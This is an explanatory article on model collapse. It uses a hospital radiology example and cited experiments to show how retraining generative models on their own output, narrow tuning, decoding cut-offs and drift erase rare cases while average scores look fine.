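# Why AI models lose rare cases without fresh data from the world

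## What does a model lose when it loses contact with the world?

A generative AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots and image generators, is a statistical approximation of the examples it learned from. The approximation is never exact, and it can get worse when developers retrain the model on model-generated material, tune it hard toward one narrow goal, or leave it unchanged while the world changes. The model tends to get worse at rare cases first. Its handling of common cases, and the average scores by which most people judge it, can look fine for a long time afterwards. The best-studied form of the problem, which comes from retraining on model output, is called model collapse. Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice, mainly because they disagree about how easily developers can avoid it by keeping their old data or checking what the model produces.

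### Fitting, sampling and the tail

A hospital archive might hold 100,000 chest X-ray reports. Most describe normal lungs or one of a few common problems, while an unusual tumour might appear in only 100 reports, or one in 1,000. The archive's distribution is the full range of cases in it and how often each occurs. The rare cases form the distribution's tail. The tail can be large in total even though each kind of case in it is rare. If 50 different findings each appear in one of every 1,000 reports, and no report contains two of them, then one report in 20 contains a rare finding.

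Training a model on the archive means fitting a distribution to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the standard formal version: the data come from an unknown distribution p_data, and training searches for settings θ that bring the model's own distribution p_θ close to it. At each point in a report, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear gives the probability of the whole report. Training adjusts the settings so that the reports in the archive become more probable. If training goes well, the finished model gives reports of the tumour a total probability of about one in 1,000. But it has only 100 examples of these reports to learn from, compared with tens of thousands for a normal chest.

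A model generates text by sampling from its fitted distribution. It picks the next word at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the fit is good, about ten in every 10,000 generated reports will mention the tumour, but most batches of 500 won't mention it at all. The mathematics of tail loss starts from this chance that a finite sample will miss a rare case.

The model's only link to real patients is its training data, so it matters a great deal where the data come from. Fresh data are newly collected observations or human-made material that no model produced, such as a new scan with a radiologist's own reading of it. Synthetic data are model outputs used to train a model.

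### Ways of losing contact

The hospital might train its next model on reports that its current model wrote. This is called recursive training, and each round of training a model and then sampling from it is one generation. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 216,307 real radiology reports in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a general language model further on the real reports and had it write new ones. They then trained the original general model on the synthetic reports alone, and repeated the cycle up to a fourth synthetic generation. The vocabulary of the reports shrank from 12,078 distinct words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample of fourth-generation reports, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained. Hospitals keep their real reports,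 so this experiment shows an extreme case and does not estimate what happens in ordinary use.

Contact can weaken even if people wrote every training example. Developers usually build a chatbot by training a model on a huge and varied body of text, then tuning it on a much smaller set of examples or rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Suppose the hospital rewards short reports in the style its senior radiologists like. The model is rewarded thousands of times for stock phrases about common findings, but hardly ever for a careful description of the tumour, because the tumour seldom appears. The model improves by the measure its developers chose, and its output becomes less varied. Narrowing is any fall in the variety of what a model produces or handles well, whatever the cause.

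A model can also become outdated without further training. Drift is the growing mismatch between a fixed model and a changing world. The technical literature uses "concept drift" for the change in the world itself, which *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines as a difference in the joint distribution p(X, y) between two points in time. In the hospital, X is the scan and y the diagnosis. A new scanner or an older population of patients changes p(X), the mix of incoming images, which is called "virtual" drift. If doctors revise the criteria for a disease, the same image may call for a different diagnosis. This changes p(y|X) and is called "real" drift. Detecting real drift typically requires newly labelled cases, because the images may look the same as before. Drift need not erase anything the model has learned. If the tumour becomes ten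 times as common after some industrial exposure, the model is unchanged, but it now receives far more of the cases it was always worst at.

A deployed model can influence what people do, and records of what they do become training data for the next model. In an example from He and colleagues, a patient has a small pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but AI-assisted reports keep stating "no acute findings". Those reports enter the patient's file and then a later training set, where the absence of disease becomes the statistical norm. A second, less visible loss may occur if the doctor, given an all-clear, never orders the follow-up scan that could have corrected the model.

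### Early and late model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. The hospital's model would still write fluent and mostly accurate reports at this stage, but they would leave out the tumour. In late model collapse, the model settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety. The hospital's model would then write nearly the same report for every patient.

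He and colleagues got close to that late stage in a second experiment, with a model that writes reports from images. In every generation, the 9,781 chest X-rays given to the model were real, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. Despite the real images, the share of distinct reports among its outputs fell from 96.2% to 0.9% over four generations, and the rate of false reassurance (reports of no acute findings in patients with a serious abnormality) rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The results for single diseases need more caution. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the model reported pneumothorax in 95% of all images in the same generation in which it classed 95% of images as normal, and those two figures are hard to reconcile.

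Mode collapse, catastrophic forgetting and drift are related terms with different meanings. Mode collapse is a lack of variety in one model's output compared with its training data, and it can arise in a single round of training without synthetic data. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of skill at an earlier task when a model trains on a new one, as when the hospital trains its chest model on knees and the model gets worse at chests. Unlike the other two, drift can happen without any change in the model's settings or outputs.

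Model collapse, mode collapse and forgetting overlap somewhat. Recursive training can produce mode collapse. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose defining forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's own predictions, which is broad enough to include models trained on their own output. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature, some of which conflict, so it helps to state what got worse and by which measure.

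### Where the ideas came from

Researchers worried about stale models decades before chatbots. In *Beyond Incremental Processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) presented STAGGER, a learning program for environments with both noise and "concepts that change over time". They saw that noise and change interact, because when a prediction fails, the learner has to work out whether the failure is a fluke or the first sign of change. This is especially hard with rare cases, since a single odd X-ray report could be a typing error or a new disease. Sanati and colleagues trace work on forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Researchers first described mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator from the 2010s.

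Recursive training became a subject of its own in 2023. In May, Shumailov et al. (2023) named model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion* and reported it in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model. In July, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) released a preprint on image generators, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, which later became a conference paper. They coined the term "Model Autophagy Disorder", after mad cow disease. Their division of recursive training into three loops has shaped the debate since. In the first loop, each model trains only on synthetic data. In the second, it trains on synthetic data plus a fixed set of real data. In the third, it gets some fresh real data every time. They concluded that quality or variety declines in the first two loops, but that both hold up in the third if there is enough fresh data. Other researchers soon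 disputed the conclusion about the fixed set.

The idea became widely known when *Nature* published the work of Shumailov and colleagues in July 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular version, in which future models become useless, is badly overstated, but they still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

### Why the tail matters

Average error is the error over all real cases, and tail error is the error over the rare ones only. The two can move independently. Suppose the hospital's model gets 5% of ordinary cases wrong and 10% of the tumour cases. Its average error is 0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 10%, or 5.005%. If it misses the tumour every time after retraining, the average rises to only 5.095%, a change that is easy to miss. If the same retraining also cut the error on ordinary cases to 4.8%, the average would fall to about 4.9%, and the hospital would record an improvement.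 A test set of 2,000 reports contains only about two tumour cases, and a larger one helps only if someone looks at those cases separately.

Medical imaging models had this problem before anyone trained them on synthetic reports. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a system that caught 98.1% of hip fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. The test set had 643 fractures, of which 81 were cervical, so the percentages imply that cervical fractures made up about an eighth of the cases but about seven of the roughly 12 missed fractures.

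They also looked at a model for detecting pneumothorax. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.77 on patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. Both models had learned from real scans, so these results show how well an average can hide a failure, whatever the cause. Finding the hidden group is also difficult. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the labels developers have.

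Outside medicine, the rare cases are often groups of people. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that these communities, and languages with little training text, may experience collapse earlier and more severely than others. This prediction is plausible on the arithmetic alone, since a group that supplies one example in 1,000 is as rare in the data as the tumour.

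Some rare cases in the data are errors, such as misspellings and botched dictation, and a model is better off without them. But frequency alone cannot distinguish a rare error from a rare disease, so someone has to check the patient again, or at least the scan.

Even a separate count for the rare category can mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on small pictures of clothing. They used bags as the rare category and added random disturbances to some of the synthetic data. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbances had moved pictures of other items into the classifier's broad "bag" category and made the real bags less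 typical, so the total held steady. A hospital could make the same mistake if it only counted how many generated reports mention the tumour.

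## Why do rare cases disappear first?

Rare cases can disappear even when every model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose the hospital discards its archive, has its model write 1,000 reports, trains the next model on those reports alone, and repeats the process with each new model. Researchers call this replacement, because each generation's data replace the last. Suppose also that each model gives every finding a probability exactly equal to its frequency in the training reports. A finding can then become more or less common only by chance, as a model writes its 1,000 reports, and a finding that appears in one report is far more likely to be missing from the next set than a finding that appears in 100.

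### The chance of missing a case

The tumour starts at a frequency p of 1 in 1,000. A single generated report leaves it out with probability 1 − p, or 0.999, and M independent reports all leave it out with probability (1 − p)^M, which is about 37% for 1,000 reports. A model trained on a batch without the tumour gives it a probability of zero and never writes about it, so none of the later models can learn it. Probability theory calls a state that a process can enter but not leave, such as zero here, an absorbing state.

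The first batch contains no tumour reports in 37% of runs, one in another 37%, two in 18%, and three or more in 8%. If it contains one, the next model's rate is again 1 in 1,000, so the next batch has the same 37% chance of containing none. That chance is about 14% after two reports and 5% after three. Weighted by how often each count occurs, these chances add about 16 percentage points to the original 37%, so the tumour is gone after two generations in 53% of runs.

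Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, extended this calculation to any number of generations. For a rare case, the chance of loss by generation k is very close to exp(−Mp × g_k), where g_1 is 1 and each later g_k equals 1 − exp(−g_(k−1)). The tumour's chance of loss is therefore 84% after ten generations. If the hospital generated 100,000 reports each time, with about 100 on the tumour, that chance would take about 290 generations to reach 50%. Suresh and colleagues state that the time to lose a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original data.

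### Why this is bad luck and not bias

Nothing in this process pushes the tumour's frequency down. If a model gives it a frequency of p, the expected number of tumour reports in the next batch is M × p, so the expected frequency is still p. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves this for simple text models and concludes that there is "no systematic force" driving any word toward extinction. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler with one chip will probably go broke soon, even though every bet is fair, because a broke gambler can't keep playing and win the money back.

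The average stays at 1 report per 1,000 because the tumour becomes more common in the few runs that keep it. After ten generations, only 16% of runs still contain the tumour, but in those runs it appears in about 6.3 reports per 1,000 on average, and 16% of 6.3 is about 1. The hospital has only one run, so it ends up with either no tumour reports or, if any remain, most likely too many.

Rare cases disappear first because their random swings are large relative to their frequency. The standard deviation of a frequency p after one generation is the square root of p(1 − p)/M. For the tumour, that is about 1 in 1,000, as large as the frequency itself. A finding that appears in 100 of every 1,000 reports has swings of about 9.5 reports, less than a tenth of its frequency, so it would take a long run of mostly downward swings to remove it.

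Biologists worked this out for genes about a century ago. In a small population, a rare variant of a gene can vanish because its few carriers happen to have no children, even if the variant does no harm. Biologists call this genetic drift, which is unrelated to drift in the sense of a changing world. The standard description is the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Riis shows that the simplest form of recursive training, one that only counts words, is exactly this model. Yoon, Hu and colleagues apply it to self-trained image generators in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024).

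The genetic theory also explains why broad measures of variety react so slowly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) measures diversity as the chance that two random samples differ. On average, this chance falls by a fraction 1/M per generation, where M is the batch size, so a batch of 1,000 loses only 0.1%. The table applies the two formulas to the hospital.

| Generation | Chance that the tumour is gone | Its average frequency where it survives (per 1,000) | Diversity left |
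|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 53% | 2.1 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 73% | 3.7 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 84% | 6.3 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 91% | 11.4 | 98.0% |

If the archive had 50 findings as rare as the tumour, about 42 of them would be gone after ten generations. Rare findings would still make up 5% of the reports on average, but only about eight different ones would appear in them.

### What happens to a bell curve

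Some data are measurements rather than categories. Suppose a model describes the widths of patients' hearts with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). For simplicity, assume the mean stays fixed at its true value. Each model generates 100 widths, and the next model estimates the variance from them.

The variance estimate is right on average, but with 100 samples it is typically off by about 14% in either direction. These errors multiply from one generation to the next. A 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves the variance at about 98% of its original value (1.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.98), a loss of about 1% per generation. At that rate, the typical variance halves in about 69 generations.

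Halving the variance reduces the probability of rare events far more than that of common ones. The probability of an event at least one original standard deviation from the mean, on either side, falls from 32% to 16%. At three original standard deviations, it falls from about one in 370 to one in 45,000, which makes such events some 120 times rarer. A doctor looking at a sample of ordinary hearts might notice that they had become a bit too similar, while nearly all the very enlarged hearts would be missing.

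Yet the expected variance, averaged over all possible runs, never changes. After 690 generations, the variance in a typical run is about a thousandth of the original, but in about 3% of runs it is above the original, sometimes far above it, and those few runs keep the average where it was. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that, as the generations go on, the probability that the variance is below any given small number approaches one, while its expected squared error grows without limit.

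The best-known theorem on model collapse covers the case where each model also estimates the mean. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the number of samples stays fixed, the variance goes to zero with probability one, and the expected squared distance between the model and the original distribution goes to infinity. They measure distance with the Wasserstein-2 metric, which depends on how far probability would have to move to turn one curve into the other. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows to infinity because of the difference between the means, not because of the lost tails. For bell curves, the squared distance has one part for the means and another for the spreads, and only the part for the means grows without limit.

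The mean drifts because each model estimates it from a finite sample of the last model's output. Each generation adds, in expectation, the original variance divided by the sample size to the mean's squared error. With 100 samples per generation, the expected squared error reaches the original variance after 100 generations and keeps growing. But a few extreme runs dominate this average too, so it doesn't describe a typical run. In almost every run, the steps get shorter as the curve narrows, and Suresh and colleagues show that the mean then settles at a finite value. A typical run ends up with almost no spread, and its mean is roughly one original standard deviation from the true mean.

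### Errors that push in one direction

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. Everything so far has concerned the first, statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples and would disappear with infinitely large ones. They regard the other two as secondary, though both can arise even with unlimited data.

Functional expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the true distribution. Suppose a disease mostly strikes people around 20 and around 70. A single bell curve fitted to their ages would peak at 45, where there are hardly any patients. Without other errors, this damage would occur only once, because a second bell curve could copy the first perfectly. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from quirks of the algorithm that adjusts the model's settings. According to Shumailov and colleagues, each error can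 make collapse worse or better. A more flexible model may cancel out some sampling noise, or it may learn the noise along with everything else.

Xu and colleagues describe recursive training as a random walk, where the sample size sets the length of the steps and the estimation method can bias their direction. For example, when a model must estimate both the mean and the variance from 100 samples, the unbiased formula for the variance divides by 99. Dividing by 100 is also common, but it makes each estimate 1% smaller. Combined with the 1% that the typical variance already loses to sampling noise each generation, this bias halves the typical variance in about 34 generations. It also lowers the expected variance, which sampling noise alone does not change.

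Larger batches shrink the random steps. Xu and colleagues show that when only the mean is being estimated and the number of synthetic samples doubles every generation, the total expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice what it was after the first fit to real data. With a constant batch size, the error has no such limit. Batches must grow even faster for a biased method than for an unbiased one, and generating and training on that much text soon becomes expensive.

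Neural networks also copy imperfectly, in ways that can slow the loss. Gilestro compared several small networks with the Wright-Fisher model. Those that generate sequences smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to cases absent from their training data. They collapsed more slowly than chance alone would predict. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained on its own pictures of handwritten digits, it went from 30 distinct kinds of image to one within 15 generations.

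Smoothing weakens the claim that a lost case can never return. A language model normally gives every word in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so the name of the tumour could reappear by chance. But the model would have no examples left to learn from about when the name belongs in a report. Gilestro found that smoothing networks also preserved spurious variants, and that a network can retain every kind of case while getting their proportions badly wrong.

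A model may also lose unusual phrases before it loses the individual words in them. Riis studied models that predict each word from the few words before it and "back off" to a shorter context when they have no example of the longer one. In one demonstration, a model based on three-word sequences learned from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and then from its own output for ten generations, each containing 120,000 words or punctuation marks. Rare three-word sequences vanished, so the model backed off more often and its prose became more generic. Modern language models work differently, and Riis offers the back-off models as a simplified case that can be solved exactly.

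### How developers cut the tail on purpose

So far each model has generated text by drawing from its full distribution. In practice developers often alter the distribution first, and the method they use to pick each token is called a decoding strategy. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts and extends them in parallel, looking for the most probable text overall.
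- Temperature changes the odds between tokens. Below 1, it favours the probable ones.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%.

Dohmatob and colleagues note in *A Tale of Tails* (2024) that top-k and top-p sampling cut off the tail immediately, while a finite sample has much the same effect unintentionally. With a finite sample, the tumour still appears in some runs by chance, but a cut-off that excludes it does so in every run, however many reports the hospital generates.

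A temperature below 1 is gentler, but its effect compounds over generations. Suppose that at some point in a report the usual word is 500 times as likely as the tumour's name. A temperature of 0.9 raises this ratio to the power 1/0.9, which makes it nearly 1,000. If the next model learns the new ratio perfectly and generates at the same temperature, the ratio grows again. After nine generations it exceeds 9 million, even without sampling noise.

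Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested how much decoding matters. They tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles. In each of nine generations, the models wrote continuations of human-written openings, and the researchers tuned fresh copies of the original models on the results. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and diversity, which is higher when a text repeats itself less. Before any training on synthetic text, perplexity was about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. Human text scored 89 for diversity. The results after nine generations were as follows:

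| Decoding | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, SmolLM2 | Diversity, GPT-2 | Diversity, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.7 | 90.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 24.4 |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 48.4 | 19.0 | 70.2 | 57.4 |
| Top-p (95%) | 49.0 | 21.8 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Full distribution | 58.6 | 14.8 | 99.8 | 91.6 |

With SmolLM2, drawing from the full distribution did almost no harm by these measures, while beam search multiplied perplexity by nearly seven. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in their language-model experiment, so part of the damage they found may come from that decoding method. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, developers have since largely stopped using beam search for conversation and creative writing.

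The GPT-2 results show why developers cut the tail. When GPT-2 sampled from the full distribution, its output stayed very diverse, but a measure of its similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100, and its perplexity was the worst of the four methods that draw at random. A model's tail contains mistakes as well as rare truths, and a weak model's tail contains more mistakes. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) gives examples in which beam search got stuck repeating itself, while sampling from the full distribution invented a word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. The paper proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. This is a sensible way to write one readable text, but the next model in a chain of replacement will learn from text that leaves out whatever fell below the cut-off.

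### How long collapse takes

Even when copying is perfect, if each generation of data replaces the last, chance alone eventually leaves only one case. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures variety, and is higher when there are more cases and they are more equally common. They estimate that there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text. Taking the formula at face value, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

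The rule's conclusion holds, but its entropy part is not correct in general. Baxter, Blythe and McKane solved the same problem for genes in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, using the standard continuous approximation to the Wright-Fisher model. For a sample size D, the expected time until one case remains is −2D times the sum, over all cases, of (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), where p is each case's starting share. This matches the entropy rule when there are only two cases. Going from two equally common cases to 1,000 would lengthen the wait tenfold under the entropy rule, but by less than half under the exact formula, which can never exceed 2D. That means at most 2,000 generations for the hospital's 1,000 reports, though the wait is still extremely long for a quadrillion tokens.

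The first case disappears long before total collapse. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the time until the first case is lost. They checked it in simulations with 100 cases of unequal frequency and a million samples per generation. The first case vanished after about 46 generations on average, whereas total collapse would take close to 2 million. They then repeatedly retrained a small neural network on its own predictions, with 30 possible states and 100,000 samples each time. Across 100 repetitions of this experiment, the first state disappeared after about 310 retrainings on average, and the spread of the results fitted the formula closely. They conclude that sampling noise was the main cause in this set-up, but they do not rule out other causes and have not tested large language models.

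A huge dataset protects a case only if it contains many copies of that case. A phrase that occurs once in a quadrillion tokens has a 37% chance of being missing from the next quadrillion, just as the tumour has a 37% chance of being missing from the next 1,000 reports. Human writing contains many phrases, names and facts this rare. Under replacement, some of them would start to disappear in the first generation, however large the dataset, even though the common cases would be safe for an extremely long time.

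### Does a model drift toward the average?

The common description of collapse as a slide toward the average roughly fits only the early stage, when the extremes thin out and the middle stays put. Findings in an X-ray report have no average, and under perfect copying any of them can be the last one left. Shumailov and colleagues show that a case's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency. If 60% of the hospital's reports describe normal lungs, the final model would call every patient normal in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it would give every patient the same abnormality, and in one run out of 1,000 that abnormality would be the tumour.

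Measurements do have an average, but the narrow peak usually settles away from it. Suppose the peak stops one original standard deviation from the true average, and its own standard deviation is a tenth of the original. The true average is then ten of the new standard deviations away, so the model would practically never produce it. With the disease that strikes at 20 and 70, almost nobody is ill at the average age of 45, so a perfect copier would end up with patients of a single age, probably near 20 or 70.

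Low temperature and greedy decoding consistently shift the output toward whatever is already most probable under the model. In the hospital example, that would be the normal report in nearly every run.

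## What happened when models were retrained on their own output?

Chance alone is slow to remove a case that has many copies in the training data, but in experiments with neural networks, rare findings have disappeared within four generations. Networks also lose rare cases because of how they learn and how researchers sample text from them. How much each cause contributes varies between experiments.

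### The first experiments, on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with only 125 million parameters (adjustable settings). They tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity on separate test articles fell from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token. A score of 34 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it had 34 equally likely options.

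To make synthetic data, the researchers cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, using beam search with five candidate texts. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times. With none of the original articles kept, perplexity rose from 34 by 20 to 28 points, which is much worse but still far better than the untuned model's 115. With a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, perplexity rose only slightly. However, these runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real articles. In both settings, the prompts were real text in every generation, so the synthetic data always depended partly on human writing.

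The researchers also used the first model to score how likely the later models' text was. Later text increasingly consisted of sequences to which the first model gave a high probability, which fits a loss of rare content. But it also included more sequences that the first model would almost never have written. These were new errors, so the later models' distributions had long tails with the wrong things in them. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The first model also made mistakes, and its continuation of the same passage described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century".

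Much of the text from later models was repetitive, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition during generation. The models then produced less likely continuations, the next models were trained on those, and perplexity was double that of the original runs.

Alemohammad and colleagues found similar damage in image generators. They measured quality by precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones. They measured variety by recall, which is roughly the share of real images that the generator could have produced. In one series, each StyleGAN2 generator trained only on images from the previous one. Faint cross-hatched marks, possibly a by-product of the network's design, grew stronger over nine generations.

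Many image generators can be set to make more realistic but less varied images, which the researchers' summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls "sampling bias" or "cherry-picking". Retraining on images made this way kept quality up for more generations but made variety fall even faster, according to SciTechDaily. Someone who judged the retraining loops by a few pictures would therefore prefer the loop that was losing rare cases sooner.

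### Clinical records

He and colleagues began every generation from the same general model, so only the data could carry damage from one generation to the next. For their 216,307 radiology reports, they used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They prompted it with only a start marker and the heading "Findings:", and sampled with a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 95%. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample, and 95% of reports followed a narrow template. The average length of the "impression", where a radiologist states a conclusion, fell only from 39 words to 34. But the standard deviation of the lengths fell from about 34 words to 7, so most short and long impressions had disappeared.

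Chance can't explain a loss this fast. A finding in one of every 1,000 reports would appear in about 216 reports in a batch of this size, so it would probably take hundreds of generations to disappear by chance. The decoding settings are a more likely cause. At a temperature of 0.7, a word that starts out 500 times less likely than the usual alternative becomes about 320,000 times less likely after two batches, even before the cut-offs are applied. He and colleagues used only one set of decoding settings for each model, so we can't tell from their results how much would have survived without those settings.

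Giving models information about real patients did not stop their output from getting worse. A larger version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, wrote discharge instructions from each patient's diagnoses and medications. Useful instructions, such as when to take a medicine or come back for a check-up, still fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words. In the separate experiment where a model wrote reports from real X-rays, its average detection rate for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%, while its rate of invented findings stayed near 20%. The rise in false reassurance therefore came mainly from findings the model missed.

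Two doctors then edited 100 discharge summaries until they were acceptable for clinical use. Each of four model generations had written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the doctors didn't know which generation had written which. The first model had trained on real summaries, yet the doctors changed 56.8% of its text. They changed 65.4% after one round of training on synthetic summaries. In the next two generations, they changed an average of 87.6% and kept less than 22% of what the model had written. The two doctors agreed fairly well. But the first model was already poor, so the test doesn't show how quickly a good one would become useless.

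Synthetic X-rays lost variety too. He et al. trained an image generator on 5,534 real X-rays and then on its own output. By the fourth generation, the share of male patients had risen from 53% to 70%, and ages had clustered around 60. The most common conditions stayed fairly stable, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became much rarer.

### Why the usual measures looked fine

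He and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 on 790 clinical notes from several medical specialties, with these results:

| Generation | Distinct words ÷ total words | Medical terms as a share of all words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.042 | 2.4% | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 2.6% | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 2.3% | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 1.8% | 303 | 440 |
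| 4 | 0.020 | 1.5% | 222 | 787 |

After one generation, the notes scored higher on the first two measures, variety and the share of medical terms, but the number of different medical terms had fallen by 29% and perplexity on real notes had more than quadrupled. Part of the apparent gain in variety probably came from length, because shorter texts repeat themselves less. Judging by the word counts, the first synthetic set had about 260,000 words, compared with 447,000 in the real notes. The share of medical terms can also rise while the number of different terms falls, for example if a model mentions pneumonia more often but never mentions a nodule.

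Counting distinct words was even more misleading for the glaucoma notes, because a simple count can't distinguish a rare diagnosis from nonsense. He and colleagues used 1,000 patient records and Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Over four generations, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 distinct words to 37,456, but most of the new words had nothing to do with eyes. The terms doctors use to tell types of glaucoma apart became 78.5% less frequent, and medication and procedure terms fell by 69%. The researchers had applied a mild penalty for repetition, which may have encouraged the unrelated words, given what a stronger penalty did to OPT-125m.

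The models also became more confident. In a run with 5,000 radiology reports per generation, the fourth-generation GPT-2 had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones. This means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 93% on its own text and about 0.5% on real text. Its own reports were easy to predict because they were nearly all alike. A developer who tested the model on data resembling its latest training set would think it had become excellent.

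Report length was not a useful sign of lost variety in the X-ray experiment. The average stayed at about 68 words while almost all the differences between reports disappeared. It could hardly have changed much, because the decoding settings required each report to have between 80 and 120 tokens.

### What helped in the clinical experiments

He et al. tried three remedies with GPT-2, starting from 5,000 radiology reports. They mixed in real reports, generated more synthetic ones, or chose the reports more carefully. The table shows some of the results after four generations. The starting model's perplexity was about 5.4.

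| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |

Using 25% real reports repaired most of the damage to perplexity, but the model wrote with even fewer distinct words than when it had no real data. These results are compatible. A model that perfectly learned a mixture of one quarter real and three quarters synthetic reports would give every real report at least a quarter of the probability that a model of real reports alone would give it. Over a 100-token report, this would raise perplexity by at most 1.4%. But three quarters of the reports it wrote would follow the synthetic template, and a low temperature would raise that share. A model can therefore still assign reasonable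 probability to unusual reports long after it has stopped writing them, and the next generation learns from the reports it writes.

Perplexity fell to 6.8 with 50% real data and to 6.2 with 75%. He and colleagues suggest that medical models may need at least 50–75% real data, but say the threshold probably varies. Their image results don't show a single threshold either. With 25% real X-rays, the error in the spread of ages was about the same as with none (10.5 years compared with 10.3), while 75% reduced it to 7.6.

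The researchers used a larger version of GPT-2 to compare reports for the filtering. They kept the synthetic reports most like real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. This roughly doubled the vocabulary to 93 words, still far below the thousands in real reports.

The paper also concludes that more synthetic data made collapse worse, but the evidence is weak. Perplexity was higher, but the 211.5 figure had a standard deviation of 209, and the larger set preserved slightly more words and medical terms. It's safer to say that the extra synthetic data didn't solve the problem.

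### Code that models wrote and reviewed

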